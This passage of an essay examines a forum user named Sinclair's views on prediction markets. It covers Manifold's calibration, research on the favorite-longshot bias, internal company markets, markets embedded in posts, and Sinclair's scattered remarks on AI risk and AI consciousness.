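Sinclair later put the puzzle to LessWrong readers in a question that begins *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*. In the most damaging reply, a reader objected that the chart used each market's average price over its whole life. A market on a coin flip, for example, might spend half its life at 50%, before the flip, and the other half at 100% or 0%. Its price would be right at every moment, but markets averaging 75% would always resolve YES and markets averaging 25% never would, which looks like severe underconfidence. Another reader switched the chart to the price at the midpoint of each market's life and found Manifold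 "basically perfectly calibrated". Kalshi, a real-money exchange, looked slightly too extreme if anything. The forecasting site Metaculus still looked underconfident, which a third reader blamed on its scoring, saying it had rewarded people with no opinion for guessing near the middle.

This does not explain the S at the close or at the three-quarter mark, but it removes much of the case against Manifold. Sinclair had called markets with very few traders "remarkably well-calibrated", a phrase Rasooly and Rozzi later used for Manifold.

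Manifold's clearest bias may be optimism. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that Manifold traders overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, in markets much like the one on the student's thesis. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, counted 6,082 markets about New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16% resolved YES. The post also reported that early prices across the site were about eight points too high, but that figure deserves little weight because the author had selected markets using facts that nobody knew at the time of the forecasts. After a reader pointed this out, the author decided to hide the post.

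Sinclair had wondered whether Polymarket, a large real-money site, showed the same curve, and thought of fitting a formula to it. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, did both, with 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket. Le's formula is

ln(true odds) = a + b × ln(market odds).

When a is zero, this raises the market's odds to the power b, and a b above 1 produces Sinclair's S. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before the close and 1.32 when the close was more than a month away. At 1.32, a price of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) means a true probability of about 95% (18 to 1). Prices were furthest off in political markets, where 70% a week ahead meant roughly 83%. Weather markets erred in the opposite direction in their last two days, with prices that were too extreme.

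Long-dated prices are less accurate, which fits the idea that traders don't want to tie up their money. But in *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) looked only at the last ten days of Kalshi markets, when money is tied up only briefly, and buyers of contracts under 10 cents still lost more than 60% of their money. A model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overrate small chances was enough to reproduce this bias, and the paper reports some evidence that it is shrinking.

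*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that purchases at 90 cents or more on Polymarket earned just 0.83%. Sinclair thought traders would pass up gains this small. But losses on unlikely outcomes were no smaller in events where traders needed less cash to bet against them, which is evidence against explaining the bias by scarce money alone. The size of the bias is also uncertain, since purchases below 10 cents lost 19% per dollar overall but gained 4% when the researchers gave each event equal weight. Sinclair seems to have been right about many political and long-dated markets but less so about Manifold, and tied-up money is probably only part of the cause.

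### Markets inside companies

In LessWrong comments probably written by summer 2023, Sinclair doubted that companies, even ones as large as Google and Microsoft, should run prediction markets for their own staff. They argued that such markets hadn't been very useful and that better software or a different office culture wouldn't fix that, because "the information just isn't valuable enough". They thought a company would do better to run polls, study its users, or let the people in charge of a project proceed.

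Information is worth gathering only if it might change a decision. Suppose a company will postpone an advertising campaign if the chance of a late product launch is above 50%. A market that moves the manager's estimate from 20% to 35% may be quite accurate, but the campaign will still go ahead, so the time staff spent trading won't have affected the decision.

Sinclair's other objection was about incentives. An engineer might pay $100 for 500 shares that each pay $1 if the product is late, while also being due a $300 bonus if it ships on time. She would then receive $500 for a delay and $300 for shipping on time, so she would be better off if her project were late. "A negative stake is the least aligned form of compensation possible," Sinclair wrote. A company could forbid such bets, but Sinclair thought it might as well design good pay instead. A ban would also stop the people most likely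 to know that a project is in trouble from expressing their doubts, unless they could do so by selling shares they already held.

They were more enthusiastic about markets on things that staff can't control, like competitors, regulators and consumer tastes, but admitted there is less reason to keep those markets inside a company.

On 8 June 2024, Keri Warr made the case for internal prediction markets in a talk at Manifest about building Anthropic's. The schedule's description of the talk says such a market is useful if it is simple, focuses on decision-makers, and balances collaboration with competition. The focus on decision-makers directly answers Sinclair's first objection, since a company can limit its market to questions whose answers somebody will act on. The balance between collaboration and competition seems aimed at something like the second objection, though a principle doesn't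 stop an engineer from profiting from a delay. These principles show that someone who had built an internal market disagreed with Sinclair, but they aren't evidence that the market improved any decision at Anthropic.

The calibration problem makes internal markets harder too. Page and Clemen (2013) point out that large organisations take time to make and carry out decisions, so they need good probabilities well in advance. Kalshi's long-range prices were its least reliable.

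### Betting on what a post claims

Sinclair was much keener on public markets, particularly those embedded in posts where people argue. In an EA Forum comment probably from 2022, Sinclair said their main benefit was to let people bet on a post's claims rather than on how well the post would do. An author could attach a market to an estimate such as "60% to 70%". Readers could judge a comment by how far it moved the price as well as by its karma, the score it gets from other users' votes. Anyone who wanted experts to scrutinize a claim could add mana to the market, giving well-informed traders more to win, which Sinclair compared to paid peer review.

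Upvotes don't distinguish between liking a comment and believing it. When Sinclair's own LessWrong comments got a lot of upvotes, Sinclair sometimes felt that the score was too high for how much they believed the comment, and that they needed to "short" it, or bet against it. They also knew of Hive, a site built on popularity that tries to reward people for upvoting future hits early. Sinclair thought that social media based on money hadn't taken off mainly because of transaction costs, bad interfaces and the difficulty of charging for information that anyone can copy, all of which they considered solvable.

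A harder problem is that an author may want a flattering price, and in a market as small as the one on the thesis, an M5 bet moves the price five percentage points. Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long such changes last in 817 Manifold markets. They randomly chose whether to bet each market's price up five points, bet it down five points or leave it alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders recovered better. A market embedded in a post on an obscure subject may have hardly any traders, so a reader should check who has been trading before trusting the price.

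After the 2024 festival, a regular Manifold user complained on the EA Forum that the site had value as "a weird form of social media" but was not an effective way to improve the world. In theory, good forecasters accumulate mana, which gives their opinions more weight. The critic objected that Manifold also gave mana to people who wrote engaging questions, reacted fastest to the news or bet on goals they could then achieve themselves. A price cited in a post would then partly reflect who had the most time to play. Some readers found these technical points useful but disliked that the critic had combined them with a complaint about who spoke at Manifest.

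Sinclair might well have accepted the label. They were more optimistic about markets as part of a product or an advertising campaign than as office tools, and once listed designing social media that is "fun and meaningful rather than divisive or draining" among their more far-fetched ideas. The disagreement is over whether a site can be fun and still produce prices worth quoting. Manifold's good calibration is some evidence that it can, but not enough, since pricing all 6,082 New Year's resolutions at 16% would have been perfectly calibrated without indicating which ones would succeed.

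The critic's most awkward example involved markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity. In some of them, a few rich traders had held the price where they wanted it, although nobody could ever collect on a bet on extinction.

### AI

Sinclair wrote on LessWrong, probably in the second half of 2023, "I have nothing to say about AI." They were explaining why they saw little reason to write long posts there, and had just said that they don't cite sources or do research. They have made a few comments on AI in passing, most of them hard to date, so they probably meant that they had nothing to offer that audience on the subject. Any AI markets they created on Manifold would show what they were curious about, but not necessarily what they believed.

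Sinclair described themself as "less certain" of near-term AI doom, in what seems to be feedback on a secular solstice. They thought humanity would one day, but not soon, become "grabby aliens", a term for civilizations that spread quickly through space and visibly change it. They wanted the event to include more down-to-earth ideas about the near future. While arguing against retirement accounts, they wrote that "the future is coming fast". They also credited LessWrong with having been ahead of other people on AI. Sinclair does not seem to have given a timeline or a probability of doom.

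Chen's most substantial comment on AI risk came in a discussion of quadratic funding, a way to pay for things that benefit everyone. The formula adds up the square roots of all donations to a project and squares the total. A hundred people who give $1 each would raise $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would raise only $100. An outside fund usually pays the difference. The proposal on the EA Forum had no outside fund, so donors would each pay a little more as others joined in.

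Sinclair found this exciting for ordinary charities but not for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In their view, AI risk was already well funded, and if money were all it took, existing organisations could buy the solution. The harder problem was getting AI developers to cooperate instead of racing. A developer who slows down alone may fall behind, and a donation to a safety group does little to change that. The argument is sound but incomplete, because working out an agreement and checking that everyone keeps to it also takes money. The comment is probably from 2022, so it is a poor guide to Sinclair's current views on funding.

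They are not opposed to technology in general. Sinclair told LessWrong's users that they "worry too much, in general", then added "Not talking about AI." Their examples were people who fretted over the name of a house or wanted to move to New Zealand for fear of nuclear war. Sinclair may have thought worry about AI was justified, or just not wanted to argue about it. In a follow-up they called on people to "accelerate", with a footnote that excluded "the bad stuff" without saying what that was. Sinclair's list of ways to remove language barriers included speeding up progress in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That is slightly at odds with their concern about racing, but it was one line in a brainstorm.

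Sinclair was sad at the thought of missing the far future, but said they would not take "existentially crazy" risks to reach the singularity, a hoped-for point at which technology transforms human life. They also joked that "my approach to AI safety is world domination," but nothing else they wrote suggests they were planning it.

In a LessWrong discussion of consciousness, Sinclair admitted to a hidden motive for starting it. They found it "grating" when people said that how we treat AI doesn't matter because it isn't conscious. That reasoning relies on the premise that only conscious beings have moral value. Sinclair asked readers whether they would stop loving their mother, or grieve as if she had died, if they learned that she no longer had any inner sense of "I".

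The user Seth Herd replied that it depended on what she had lost. He would still value her if she had vivid experiences but no sense of being an individual, but would consider her already gone if she experienced nothing at all. Sinclair then proposed a case in between, a mother who keeps her memories but lives on autopilot, like a driver in a trance. This fit Sinclair's view that consciousness is a kind of algorithm, which people may run more at some times than at others. If consciousness comes in degrees, it is not obvious where to draw the line for a rule that gives moral value only to conscious things.

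In a related thread, Sinclair pointed out that people care more about their friends than about strangers, who are just as conscious. Another user, Eli Tyre, replied that caring about someone is different from owing them something, and that he could have duties to a being he didn't care about at all. This strong reply also weakens the example of the mother, because her child's love doesn't show what a stranger would owe her. The distinction may have mattered less to Sinclair, who told another user that they didn't really believe in moral facts that hold for everyone. Sinclair was arguing against one reason for ignoring how people treat AI, and did not claim that any AI system is conscious or say what people might owe it.
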